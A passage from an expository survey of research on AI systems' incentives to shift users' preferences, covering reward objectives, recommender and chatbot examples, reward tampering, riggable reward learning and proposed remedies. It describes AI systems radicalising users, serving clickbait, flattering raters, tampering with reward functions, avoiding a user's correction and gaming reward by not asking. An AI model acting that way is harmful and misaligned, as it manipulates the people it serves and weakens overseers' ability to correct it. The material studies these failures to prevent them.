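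The change in Derek's wants adds nothing to the assistant's score. It comes with the life he originally ranked highest. Everitt and colleagues' narrower definition counts only changes that help the score, so by that definition the assistant would have no incentive to change his wants. Some people would also say that the assistant did what Derek wanted, since he cared more about poetry than about happiness. That defence is plausible for the first push, but weaker for the years of encouragement afterwards, when Derek wants to stop.

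Another example in the paper has the same structure, but the person's goal is less sympathetic. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, so he scores his situation −1. The AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three or four units, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI has to make him aim for three to get him to drink two. His original self would score the result a perfect 0, but the man, now anxious and still a unit short, scores it −5. The paper acknowledges that this case is implausible, but nobody could defend the outcome by saying that he had accepted these drawbacks.

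### How far ahead the system looks

Under real-time reward, Bob was safe at a horizon of 2 but not at a horizon of 3. Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens in a class of models. They assume finitely many states and actions, no randomness, and two cognitive states, an original θ₀ and an altered θ₁. The person moves from θ₀ to θ₁ only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a particular reachable state, and she never moves back.

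Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that a policy π earns in the long run, if the world starts in state s and the person in θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) · (total real-time reward over h steps), as h → ∞.

Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state of the world just after the influencing action. The theorem says that if there is a policy π and a positive number ε with

r̄(π, s*, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

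where the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never influence her, then real-time reward has an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the system can earn more per step from the altered person than it could ever earn from the original one, then with enough steps ahead of it every best policy alters her.

The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the place where influence is possible, takes the influencing action and then follows π. Along the way, this policy may collect less reward than the best policy that leaves her alone, but the shortfall, C, is fixed however long the horizon. After the change, it gains an average of g more per step than the other policy, where g is greater than ε. Its lead after H steps is therefore roughly gH − C, which is positive once H exceeds C/g. Because the model is finite, there are only finitely many policies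 that leave her alone, and beyond a certain horizon the constructed policy does better than all of them. Any optimal policy must therefore influence her.

For Bob, the lead is 100(H − 2) − 10H = 90H − 200. The theorem doesn't cover his case, because leaving him alone undoes the change. But a version of the example with a permanent change would have the same two totals, and the theorem would apply to it.

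The theorem doesn't specify how many steps are needed before altering someone increases total reward. If the change loses 200 points and then gains a hundredth of a point per step, it takes 20,000 steps to make up the loss. The theorem also gives every step equal weight, whereas many training methods give later rewards less weight. Suppose each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before it and the process runs forever. A short calculation shows that altering Bob then increases total reward only if γ is above 0.55, so a recommender with a lower γ would never do it. The theorem applies equally to good changes. A music service that gradually taught a listener to love opera, and so got her to listen more, would meet the theorem's condition.

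The proof assumes that people can move into states in which they give a system higher scores for less effort, so its conclusion applies to real people only if they can.

Keeping the horizon short is an obvious but partial remedy. It removes influence that takes several steps to carry out or to make up for the reward it initially sacrifices, but not influence that raises reward immediately and lowers it later. In the paper's clickbait example, a recommender can show a reader solid news or a misleading headline. The headline gets a better response at first but leaves her disillusioned, so she responds less to whatever comes next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that news scores 5 and clickbait 8 while she trusts the site, and that everything scores 2 once she doesn't. A recommender with a horizon of 1 picks the headline, since 8 is more than 5. With a horizon of 2, it starts with news, which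 gives up to 5 + 8 = 13, while starting with the headline gives 8 + 2 = 10.

The 8 in that last sum comes from clickbait at the second step. If a recommender's dealings with the reader had a known final step, it would serve news until that step and then serve clickbait, exploiting her trust. A recommender that always plans two steps ahead never reaches a final step, so it always serves news.

The clickbait example helps to explain why earlier researchers disagreed about how to prevent influence. Some recommended short horizons and others long ones because they had different kinds of influence in mind. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, but they warn that a longer horizon may also let a recommender find ways to make people addicted.

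An incentive to influence the person can also disappear as the horizon gets longer. In one of the paper's models, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point at every step. Influence is the better plan for every horizon from 6 to 15 and for no other. In another constructed case, influence is the better plan at every odd horizon and at no even one. That case is unlikely to arise in practice, but it shows that there is no general rule about which horizons are safe.

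It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by how much they would add to a user's viewing time over the whole session. A recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted session time seems myopic, because it makes one choice at a time without planning later ones. But the prediction includes everything the user watches afterwards, including videos that the same recommender will pick. Developers repeatedly retrain the predictor on data from the recommender's latest version. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process ends at the policy that a system planning for the whole session would have chosen. Real services fall short of these conditions, since their users and content keep changing and they filter and reorder the recommendations for other reasons, but the period covered by the metric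 may still determine how far ahead the system effectively optimizes.

### From the model to recommenders and chatbots

Carroll and colleagues match their objectives to existing products by when each product collects its scores. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning usually earns reward for engagement at each step. Whether Bob clicks on a video depends on his state when he sees it, so a click is a score from θₜ, and total clicks are a form of real-time reward. Training a chatbot on human ratings corresponds to final reward, since raters compare finished answers.

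The same chatbot could be trained on any of the three objectives. If the user gives a thumbs up or down after every reply, and developers train the system to maximise the total over a conversation, the objective is close to real-time reward. If she rates the conversation once, at the end, it is final reward. If developers interview her beforehand about what she wants, then train on long simulated conversations scored by her answers, it is initial reward. In Bob's case, this choice determines whether he becomes a conspiracy theorist, though a product team might regard it as a matter of interface design.

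The correspondence depends on three simplifying assumptions. The system's record of events must contain enough information to determine the person's cognitive state. People in the same situation and cognitive state must change in the same way. Training must cover the range of situations and people that the system will meet later. The first assumption is at least a fair approximation for a recommender that has years of a user's clicks.

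Final reward fits chatbots less well, because a paid annotator takes no part in the conversation and the transcript contains no information about her state of mind. Training directly rewards influence over her, not over the user. To make final reward fit, the paper treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a step and assumes that every annotator starts each answer in the same state and forms her opinion as she reads. The paper concedes that this stretches the idea of preference change, since only her opinion of one answer relative to another changes.

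If the whole answer counts as a single step, the same training looks myopic instead, and the paper lists it under both headings. In Bob's case with a horizon of 1, the conspiracy theory scores 100 under final reward and leaving him alone scores 10. Under a myopic objective, which uses the scores Bob would give before the step changes him, the conspiracy theory scores −100 and leaving him alone still scores 10. So the mapping alone can't settle what training on ratings rewards. That also depends on how much an answer can change the person who reads it before she rates it.

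Without the three simplifications, a learned reward function blends the scores of many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues think, but do not prove, that their tidy correspondences are then, if anything, too favorable to current methods, because there is no reason to expect a haphazard blend to strike the right balance between a person's different selves. They also say that clickbait and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, are consistent with their analysis. That is true, but it supports the analysis only slightly, because a rater who liked flattery all along would reward a flattering answer without any change in her preferences.

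The models also assume that the system fully knows the person's cognitive state and how each action would affect it. This strengthens the argument about whose preferences should count, since the difficulty remains even without uncertainty. But it makes the models a poor guide to what a real system will do, since a real system has to discover in training that influencing people increases its reward.

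### How much depends on the numbers

The authors chose Bob's score of 100 rather than measuring it, and they acknowledge that the ambiguity in his case depends on such choices. Let b be the score that altered Bob gives to each conspiracy theory. Under real-time reward, showing him the theories throughout earns b(H − 1) − 100, compared with 10H for leaving him alone. If b is 20 instead of 100, showing them earns more reward only when the horizon is at least 13, and if b is 10 or less, it never does.

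Results about real-time reward and final reward also require a common scale for the scores of different selves, the same assumption that Pettigrew needs for his averages. Suppose we divide both of altered Bob's scores by 10, so that he gives 10 to conspiracy theories and −10 to being left alone. This doesn't change what he wants. But influencing him no longer increases the total at any horizon under real-time reward, and the two plans tie under final reward, so by the formal definition there is no incentive. Results about initial reward don't require a common scale, because all the scores come from one state.

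The paper's defence is that its values are ones a person might plausibly report if researchers asked him in each state to rate each action, and that its examples only have to show that a failure can occur. That is enough for this purpose, but it leaves open how often failures occur. In practice, engagement metrics also impose a common scale, whether or not it makes sense, because a click from altered Bob counts the same as a click from original Bob. A philosopher who denies that the two Bobs' satisfactions can be compared has a reason not to maximise clicks, but a system that maximises them still gains by turning Bob into whichever version clicks more.

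Carroll and colleagues argue that concluding from the scores that the recommender does Bob a favour by converting him requires two assumptions, both of which philosophers dispute. The first is that the scores of different selves are comparable, and the second is that a life is as good as the sum of its moments. Someone who accepts both could argue that altered Bob really does get 100 from every conspiracy theory, so the example looks bad only because the reader dislikes conspiracy theories.

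They also construct a case in which the person's two selves agree. In her original state, she gives a score of 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced by the system. In her altered state, she gives 25 and 20. In both states she prefers to be left alone, by a margin of 5 points. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 in real-time reward, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The policy that maximizes real-time reward therefore overrides a preference she has in both states, to keep her in the state where she scores everything higher. A committed hedonist could still approve if the higher scores mean she is much happier, but anyone who thinks her own settled view should decide has to reject real-time reward, at least in this case.

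Another suggestion is that original Bob has understated his objection. If a conspiracy theory will change the rest of his life, he should score it at −100 for every remaining step, and then influencing him would not be worthwhile. But if original Bob is allowed to make his scores more extreme to get the outcome he wants, altered Bob may do the same, and neither has a reason to stop.

### The same numbers with a welcome influence

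An AI personal trainer can either nudge Diana to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once a nudge has energised her, she scores a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, and she then wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired and will resent it. Diana's example has the same scores and transition rule as Bob's and differs only in its story.

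Many people would side with original Bob against the conspiracy theorist and with energised Diana against the tired one. The mathematics shows nothing about harm. Carroll and colleagues use the two cases to show that, if both judgments are correct, no objective that depends only on the model's structure can get both cases right, because it must recommend the same policy in each. A developer could write separate objectives for fitness apps and news feeds, but a general-purpose assistant or a social media feed regularly deals with both kinds of influence, so it needs an objective that distinguishes between them.

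One could object that a fuller model would include the facts that distinguish the cases. Perhaps Bob's videos mislead him and Diana's nudges don't, or perhaps Diana signed up for a trainer. The authors agree that such facts matter but doubt that developers could collect them all and express them as rewards. Their formalism also has no direct way to express that a person minds how she changes, as opposed to what happens at each step. They suggest extending it so that reward functions can score changes from one cognitive state to another.

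Other researchers would change the approach more radically. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose governing how a person's preferences develop over time rather than satisfying any fixed set of preferences. Both proposals fit the lesson of Bob and Diana that the scores alone don't show which changes are acceptable. Someone who governs how preferences develop still has to say which developments are good.

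### What counts as doing nothing

The no-action baseline is easy to picture for Diana's trainer, which can stay silent. It is harder to define for a video site, which has to put something on its front page, or a chatbot, which has to reply. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing solid news as doing nothing because a site that ranked posts by readers' votes would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default instead, the myopic recommender would have no influence incentive, and the one that looked further ahead and kept the reader's trust would have one.

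The paper argues that the baseline is useful for theory even where it is hard to pin down, and that designers should be more cautious about influence where they can't say what inaction would be. Researchers have approximated the baseline in practice, for example by estimating how users' tastes would have developed without the recommender. The difficulty of defining it also has limited consequences, because none of the three objectives refers to the baseline, which determines only whether a change in the reader counts as influence. The myopic recommender earns 8 from the headline and 5 from the news whichever of them counts as doing nothing, and the reader ends up disillusioned in either case.

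## Objectives designed to remove the incentive, and what each gives up

Real-time, final and initial reward each favor objectionable behavior in at least one of the cases above. Researchers have therefore looked for objectives that don't reward a system for changing the person, or that reward it only for changes she has reason to accept. Most of these proposals remove the incentive they target, but the resulting system usually either still influences her as a side effect or can do very little for her.

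### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Researchers call the arrow diagrams described earlier *causal influence diagrams*. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for the score, and a circle for anything else that matters, such as a person's opinions. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it decides. An objective can reward the system for influencing a person only if a chain of arrows runs from a decision through her cognitive state to the score.

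Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, add a second rule for cases where every route from a person's feedback to the system's score passes through the system's own later decisions. The feedback then matters only as information, so the system's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative, for instance by asking the person a clearer question.

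A system that learns from people could make its reward function more generous by rewriting the program that computes the reward or by influencing the feedback that trains that program. Everitt and colleagues class both as reward-function tampering, and both appear in the diagram as a path from an action through the reward function to the score.

If a system rewrites the code that measures a person's wants, her wants stay the same, and an engineer who inspects the code can see that it no longer measures them. If the system influences her feedback instead, it changes her while the code runs as designed. Engineers can try to lock a system out of its own code, but they can't prevent it from interacting with the person it serves. Whether a conversation that alters her feedback counts as tampering depends on which kinds of influence the designers meant to allow.

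A remedy for code tampering can also make feedback tampering worse. Everitt and colleagues use a small grid in which a robot should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the robot passes the user, she corrects the mistake. The robot can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward maximiser switches both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

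Suppose the designers make the robot judge every plan by its current reward function. It no longer gains anything by stepping on the tiles. But if it foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, its best plan is to stay away from the user, which is a form of lock-in. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive too, by having the robot plan as though its current reward function would govern all its later actions.

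Applied to a person, the same rule scores each plan by what the person wants now and updates whenever those wants change. It protects original Bob from the conspiracy theories, and it follows him if he changes his mind on his own. It does badly with the reader in the clickbait example, who prefers the misleading headline while she trusts the site. The system shows her the headline and she ends up disillusioned, even though the system got no reward for disillusioning her.

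### Learning what someone wants without steering the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their goal from people while already acting on it. In its main example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent, whose answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to achieve, so it yields 10 points and medicine yields 1. Whether the child can gain by choosing which parent to ask depends on the answers it expects.

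| What the child expects | Average from asking mother | Average from asking father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will answer "banker" and father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

A learning process is *unriggable* if the goal the system can expect to end up with, averaged over the possible answers, is the same whatever it does:

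E[R | π] is the same for every policy π.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on facts that the system's actions cannot alter, so asking about the goal can only reveal it. For example, a child might learn which career to pursue by asking a parent. This process is uninfluenceable if the parents agree. If they answer independently, they may disagree. The goal then depends on which parent the child asks, and no fact settled the right career beforehand.

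In the last row, the child picks its own goal by picking which parent to ask. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because it then scores 9 by the banker's standard rather than 1 by the doctor's. Yet by the banker's standard alone, asking her earns 9 instead of 10, and by the doctor's alone, it earns 0 instead of 1. The child accepts a loss by either standard in order to be judged by the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the process leads to this kind of certain loss.

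The child can also gain by not asking its parents. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in a grid-world version where both parents would always answer "doctor". Until the agent asked, its score was the average of the banker and doctor goals. It learned to walk straight to the banker's money without asking either parent, for a nominal score of 4.9. It scored −0.1 on the doctor goal, which either parent would have given it.

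Making a learning process unriggable does not always remove the incentive to manipulate it. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose colour depends on a coin flip and whose goal is for that colour to win. Before the flip, it can swap the two goals so that it will be rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, if half of an assistant's users want to read more and half want to watch more television, the assistant could swap the two groups' wishes without changing the average.

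Armstrong and colleagues suggest making a process uninfluenceable by defining the system's goal with a counterfactual. If a system is told to pursue the goal that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to pursue the goal that somebody *would have* written had nobody switched it on, because what it writes is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

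Making the learning process uninfluenceable has a serious drawback for a product that is supposed to respond to what people tell it. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. For an uninfluenceable one, the designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking. And if a person forms some of her preferences by talking to the assistant, the counterfactual version of her who never used it may not have preferences about those things.

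### Why uncertainty about her preferences doesn't settle it

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and an AI system work towards the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what it is. The system has to learn the reward from what she does and what she tells it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The system has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because her answers and corrections are evidence about the reward it is trying to maximise.

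Everitt and colleagues argue that such a system cannot tamper with its reward function, because that function is a fixed fact about the person. Under some further assumptions, its only reason to influence her feedback is to make it more informative about that fact. This can still go wrong, as in their example of a system that forcibly interrogates someone to find out what she wants. But this kind of system would be a large improvement on one that gains by changing what she wants.

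The protection depends on how the system interprets the user's behaviour. The system never observes her true reward function, so it can't check its interpretation against experience, and the designers have to supply that interpretation. The standard choice assumes that she acts more or less rationally in pursuit of a fixed goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that this assumption doesn't hold for feedback the system has distorted.

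In the job example, suppose the assistant starts with even odds on whether the woman wants to leave or to stay. Its model assumes that people who want to stay tell it they are happy 90 per cent of the time, and people who want to leave do so 10 per cent of the time. After a few encouraging conversations she sincerely reports that she is happy. The assistant's probability that she wants to stay rises to

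(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The system had no incentive to persuade her, because under its model persuasion can't change what she wants. But it did persuade her, and then wrongly concluded that she had probably wanted to stay all along.

Better designers might tell the system that nearly everyone reports being happy after such conversations, whatever they wanted before. The system would then not treat her answer as evidence, and the odds would stay even. That is right if she was talked into staying, but wrong if she thought the matter over and changed her mind for good reasons. Neither model can represent a woman who wanted to leave in March and wants to stay in June, because both assume that everything she says reflects a single fixed preference.

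Designers can let the hidden preference change over time, but then they have to specify which reward the person and the system jointly maximise. If they choose the reward of her state at each moment, the system can gain by moving her into a state that is easier to please, as under real-time reward. If they choose the reward of her first state, lock-in returns. An assistance game describes how a system should learn a standard it doesn't know, but when preferences change, someone must first choose that standard.

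### Giving no credit for gains that run through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* takes a different approach, for cases in which designers can't specify what a person's preferences ought to be. They mark her preferences as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for them and easy to do damage by acting on them deliberately. The system then earns credit only for effects on the score that don't pass through the delicate part of the world. In the notation of the job example, it maximises

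u(x(a), θ̄),

where θ̄ is the state the person would have been in if the system had taken some default action.

In the illustration, which does not involve preferences, a robot's task is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns 1 point, because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the robot arrives. The short way earns 10, but a man is standing on the path. The robot can push him into the river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short way. An ordinary reward maximiser does this and collects 10 points.

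Under the path-specific objective, the man's position counts as the delicate part. The designers score every plan as though he were still on the path, whatever the robot does to him. The short way is then worth 0 even after barging, so the robot takes the long way for 1 point. If he falls in by accident, the robot takes that as its new starting point and uses the short way, and its score includes no reward for pulling him out.

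The paper points out that a penalty for barging would also have worked here. The path-specific method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty, because nobody can list which changes to a person's politics or tastes would be bad.

The method removes the incentive to use the man as a means, but it does not stop a robot from knocking him into the river while hurrying past on another errand. The paper therefore requires the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. It hypothesizes that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are already exposed to many conflicting influences, but it says that stability is hard to prove.

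The paper also describes how this approach could fail. Suppose the content a person currently finds most interesting would also radicalise her. In invented numbers, an inflammatory video scores 8 by her present tastes and a measured one scores 6. With her tastes held at θ̄, the recommender still chooses the inflammatory video, and she is radicalised. The recommender gains nothing from the change in her, and a causal influence diagram of its objective would correctly show no incentive to cause it. In the paper's recommender simulation, where users grow more interested in whatever they see, even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat. Accurate recommendations shifted them faster because they showed each user the same topics more often.

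The score is also hard to compute. Designers need to know what would have happened if an action had affected the rest of the world as usual but left the person in the state she would have been in under the default. For more than one step, experiments alone can't establish this, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to choose the default. The paper's options include holding her state fixed, which brings back some of the rigidity of initial reward, and predicting how it would have developed under a trusted policy.

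### Scoring by the person she would have become

Besides real-time, final and initial reward, Carroll and colleagues consider these five objectives:

- *natural-shifts reward*: Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ), where the state she would have been in at each step, had the system done nothing, scores that step;
- *constrained real-time reward*: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), as in real-time reward, but choosing only among policies that leave the development of her cognitive state exactly as it would have been;
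- *myopic reward*: R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), maximised one step at a time;
- *privileged reward*: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*), where the designers choose one state θ* to score everything;
- *ParetoUD*: no single sum, but a rule that a policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state she could reach.

Natural-shifts reward is less tied to a person's starting preferences than initial reward, because it scores each step by the preferences he would have had by then if the system had left him alone. In the example where Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when developers recorded his preferences, a system maximizing initial reward shows him conspiracy theories forever. Left alone, however, he would have become his original self after one step, so natural-shifts reward uses his preferences as a conspiracy theorist to score only the first step. The best policy is then to show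 him one theory, for 100 points, and leave him alone afterward, for 10 points a step.

Natural-shifts reward fails on clickbait. If the site had shown only solid news, the reader would have kept trusting it, so the objective keeps using the trusting reader's scores, which are 8 for each clickbait headline and 5 for each news story. The system therefore serves headlines at every step and counts 8 points for each, long after the actual reader has stopped believing any of them. The same problem arises with Derek the poet. Without the assistant he would have stayed ambitious, so the objective scores his miserable years as the ambitious Derek would.

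Constrained real-time reward rules out both the headlines and pushing Derek into poetry, because each would change the person's wants or beliefs. It allows only help that leaves these unchanged, such as finding a faster route to the office. Little help meets this condition. If the woman in the job example would make friends and pick up new ambitions at her new job, the assistant may not find it for her. Carroll and colleagues report that in most of their examples, the only policy this objective allows is to do nothing.

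A system trained on myopic reward picks the clickbait headline, as already shown, and it also gives up useful planning. Suppose a language learner would score a grammar drill 2 today and a word game 4, but the drill would let her hold a conversation next month that she would score 20. A myopic tutor would always pick the game because it counts only today's score.

The four rules other than privileged reward treat Diana and Bob the same way, because their cases have the same numbers. If both start in their original states, all four leave Bob alone and never nudge Diana to exercise.

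### Choosing which self is right

Privileged reward can treat Bob and Diana differently, because the designers can choose to count the scores of the original Bob and the energised Diana. This requires them to decide which self is right. That may be reasonable for a fitness app, especially if the user agreed to it. For a general assistant, somebody would have to pick the right self for every person and every question.

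The most ambitious version uses the preferences of a self that doesn't exist yet. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. A more modest version, also on Carroll and colleagues' list, adjusts a person's apparent preferences to correct for known biases in reasoning. Either would help the woman whom the assistant misled, because a fully informed version of her would know what the job market is like and would give her present job a score of 3.

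Idealising preferences helps less with the contented woman, who has no false beliefs to correct. Whether she would still be content after further reflection depends on what kind of reflection the designers imagine. She may want to leave after hearing the best case for ambition, but to stay after a course in Stoic philosophy. The idealised state may also be unreachable under any policy, and Carroll and colleagues leave such states out of their model because including them would require still more value judgments.

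Even with the right θ*, a person may not be at peace with the result, because maximising by θ* can change her preferences away from it. Derek's ambition to be a poet led him to hate poetry in the same way. A truly ideal standard would account for this and rate the plan lower, but then θ* must already specify how much the later Derek's misery matters.

### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing among a person's selves. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns, on average, when a single state θ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

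EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

The rule allows influence, provided that no self would rather the system had done nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy in the group is better for one self without being worse for another.

Suppose a tutor could teach a woman to read music. Before the lessons, she scores having them 6 and going without them 5. Afterwards, she would score having them 20 and going without them 2. Both selves favour the lessons, so ParetoUD allows the tutor to go ahead even though they will change her. In another case, both selves prefer that she be left alone, but the altered self scores everything 20 points higher. Maximising real-time reward would alter her, while ParetoUD gives the intuitive answer, which is to leave her alone. ParetoUD never adds one self's score to another's,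 so it needs no common scale between them.

With Bob, the vetoes leave nothing to choose from. Suppose the recommender shows him conspiracy theories at k of the H steps. By original Bob's scores the total is

10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k.

Doing nothing earns 10H, so showing Bob even one conspiracy theory fails the test, and inaction is the only policy that passes. Most people would welcome that result for Bob. But the same rule applies to Diana's trainer, and it blocks every nudge because her tired self would reject it.

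The job example shows a stranger consequence. Leave aside the option of misleading her, and let each self score the job the woman ends up with:

| Action | Scored by the woman who wants to leave | Scored by the contented woman |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 9 |
| Find a new job | 6 | 6 |
| Talk her into contentment | 3 | 9 |

The contented woman would rather keep her present job, so she vetoes the search for a new one. The rule counts her because the assistant could create her, even though she will never exist unless it does. The rule permits talking the woman into contentment, because this leaves her in the same job and therefore ties with doing nothing on both scales. If her original self could score persuasion even one point lower, she would veto it too, leaving only inaction.

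Under ParetoUD, a system's power to change people can therefore limit how much it helps them. Each additional state it could push a person into can add a veto but never remove one. If an assistant could turn its user into a fanatic, it could not help her with anything the fanatic would object to. Designers could exclude selves that only manipulation would produce, but they would then have to define manipulation, which ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

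Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious. They suggest that developers should ask whether to build a system at all if it can do nothing unambiguously good in some domain. This advice is sound for a system whose main effect is to spread conspiracy theories, but harder to accept for one that acts as a personal trainer.

### Letting an assistant keep up, within limits

Two papers from 2026 assume that assistants will influence people whatever objectives the assistants have. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants store a picture of their values. In each period, the picture M moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's actual values V, and V moves a fraction α of the way towards M because she relies on an assistant that acts on it. As she learns from her circumstances, her values move a fraction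 w of the way towards E, the values that would suit those circumstances best. Her neighbours also influence her, and there is some random variation.

A short calculation from these rules shows what the assistant does to her. Ignore the neighbours and the randomness, and let circumstances change at a steady rate v. In the long run the picture trails her values by v/λ, and her values trail her circumstances by

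(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant, the lag would be v/w. If α is 0.2 and the assistant updates slowly, with λ at 0.05, the lag is five times as large. With λ at 0.5, it is only 1.4 times as large. The assistant increases her lag although nothing in the model rewards it for doing so, because it acts on an outdated estimate of what she wants and she partly adopts that estimate.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people change. Their model assumes the incentive it studies, so it can't show how strong that incentive is in real life. It also assumes that there is a best set of values for each set of circumstances, which many people would dispute. Adapting faster also has a drawback, because an assistant that updates immediately will serve the user's newest preferences even if it caused them.

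Kanwal and Tran would let the influence happen and put a limit on it. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but it may use only policies that satisfy several constraints, and one of these is an influence budget. Let Δ(t) be the distance between her expected preferences at time t under the system's policy and her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀. The policy must satisfy

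Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t,

where B is the total budget and δ_max is the limit for each step.

Suppose a viewer prefers 20-minute videos and would keep preferring them under the baseline. A recommender shifts her preference to 18 minutes and keeps it there, so Δ is 2 every week. If B is 30, the budget is used up after 15 weeks, and the recommender must have let her return to her old preference by then. The sum therefore penalises lasting changes much more than brief ones. This is appropriate when the change is a shorter attention span, but it would equally penalise a tutor who gave a pupil a lasting love of mathematics.

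The formula limits Δ(t), her distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran present the limit for each step as a limit on the speed of change. With δ_max at 3, the recommender may shift her by 3 minutes in a single week, but it may never shift her by 4 minutes, however gradually. A speed limit would instead restrict how much that distance can grow from one week to the next.

The budget also compares only averages. If a recommender tossed a coin and pushed her towards 10-minute videos on heads and 30-minute videos on tails, her expected preference would still be 20 minutes, so the recommender would have used none of its budget. Constrained real-time reward would detect this because it compares the full range of possible outcomes. Designers could fix both faults by changing the formula while keeping the idea.

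Distance alone can't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so Kanwal and Tran add other constraints. One forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, which would stop the assistant from misleading the woman about the job market. Another requires that she endorse what happened when she looks back at the end. The contented woman does, so her protection has to come mainly from the budget.

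### Who decides what would have happened otherwise?

For real-time, final and initial reward, the no-action baseline only determined whether a change counted as influence. In natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward, ParetoUD and the influence budget, the baseline is part of the rule, so choosing a different one changes what the system does. If a news site uses clickbait as its baseline, constrained real-time reward requires it to keep readers as disillusioned as clickbait would have made them, because showing them solid news would count as forbidden influence.

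Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of the baseline π₀ open. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They admit that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when a person's preferences are already becoming harmful, as in addiction. An assistant that stayed close to that baseline would have to let the addiction develop.

They don't specify who should choose. The company that runs the system has the data to estimate a baseline, but it also has an interest in the result. If it picks its present product as π₀, the budget restricts only influence beyond what the product already exerts. The user has a better claim to decide how much she is willing to change. She could set a limit before she starts, much as the woman in the job example could say in advance whether she wants help in becoming content. If she is asked after years of use, though, her answer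 may reflect the product's influence. A regulator could require comparison with a competent human professional where one exists, as for tutors and therapists. A video feed that chooses the next clip for each viewer has no obvious human counterpart, so the regulator would need to estimate how viewers' tastes would have developed without the feed, probably from the company's own data.

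## Simulated recommender systems that shift their users

A company or regulator that estimates how viewers' tastes would have developed without a feed needs a way to check the estimate. It can't check against real people's preferences, because nobody can observe them directly. Clicks are evidence of what people want, but they also depend on what the feed offered. Past records come from whichever recommender was running at the time, so they can't show how a different one would have affected the same people.

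Researchers therefore often simulate both the user and the recommender. The simulated user is a program that stores preferences as numbers and has a rule for how those numbers change as it interacts with the recommender. Researchers can read its preferences at any moment and compare them with the ones it started with. The drawback is that they wrote the rule themselves, so it may not match how real people's preferences change.

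### Moving users to where they are easier to predict

In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preference as a direction on a circle, and each item of content as another direction. An item's value to her is the cosine of the angle between the two, so a perfect match is worth 1 and the opposite of what she wants is worth −1. At each step the recommender shows her a mix of content and she picks an item x with probability

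P(x) ∝ (share of x in the feed) · exp(β · value of x to her).

The number β measures how predictable her choices are. If it is 0, her preferences don't affect her choice, and if it is large, she nearly always picks the closest match.

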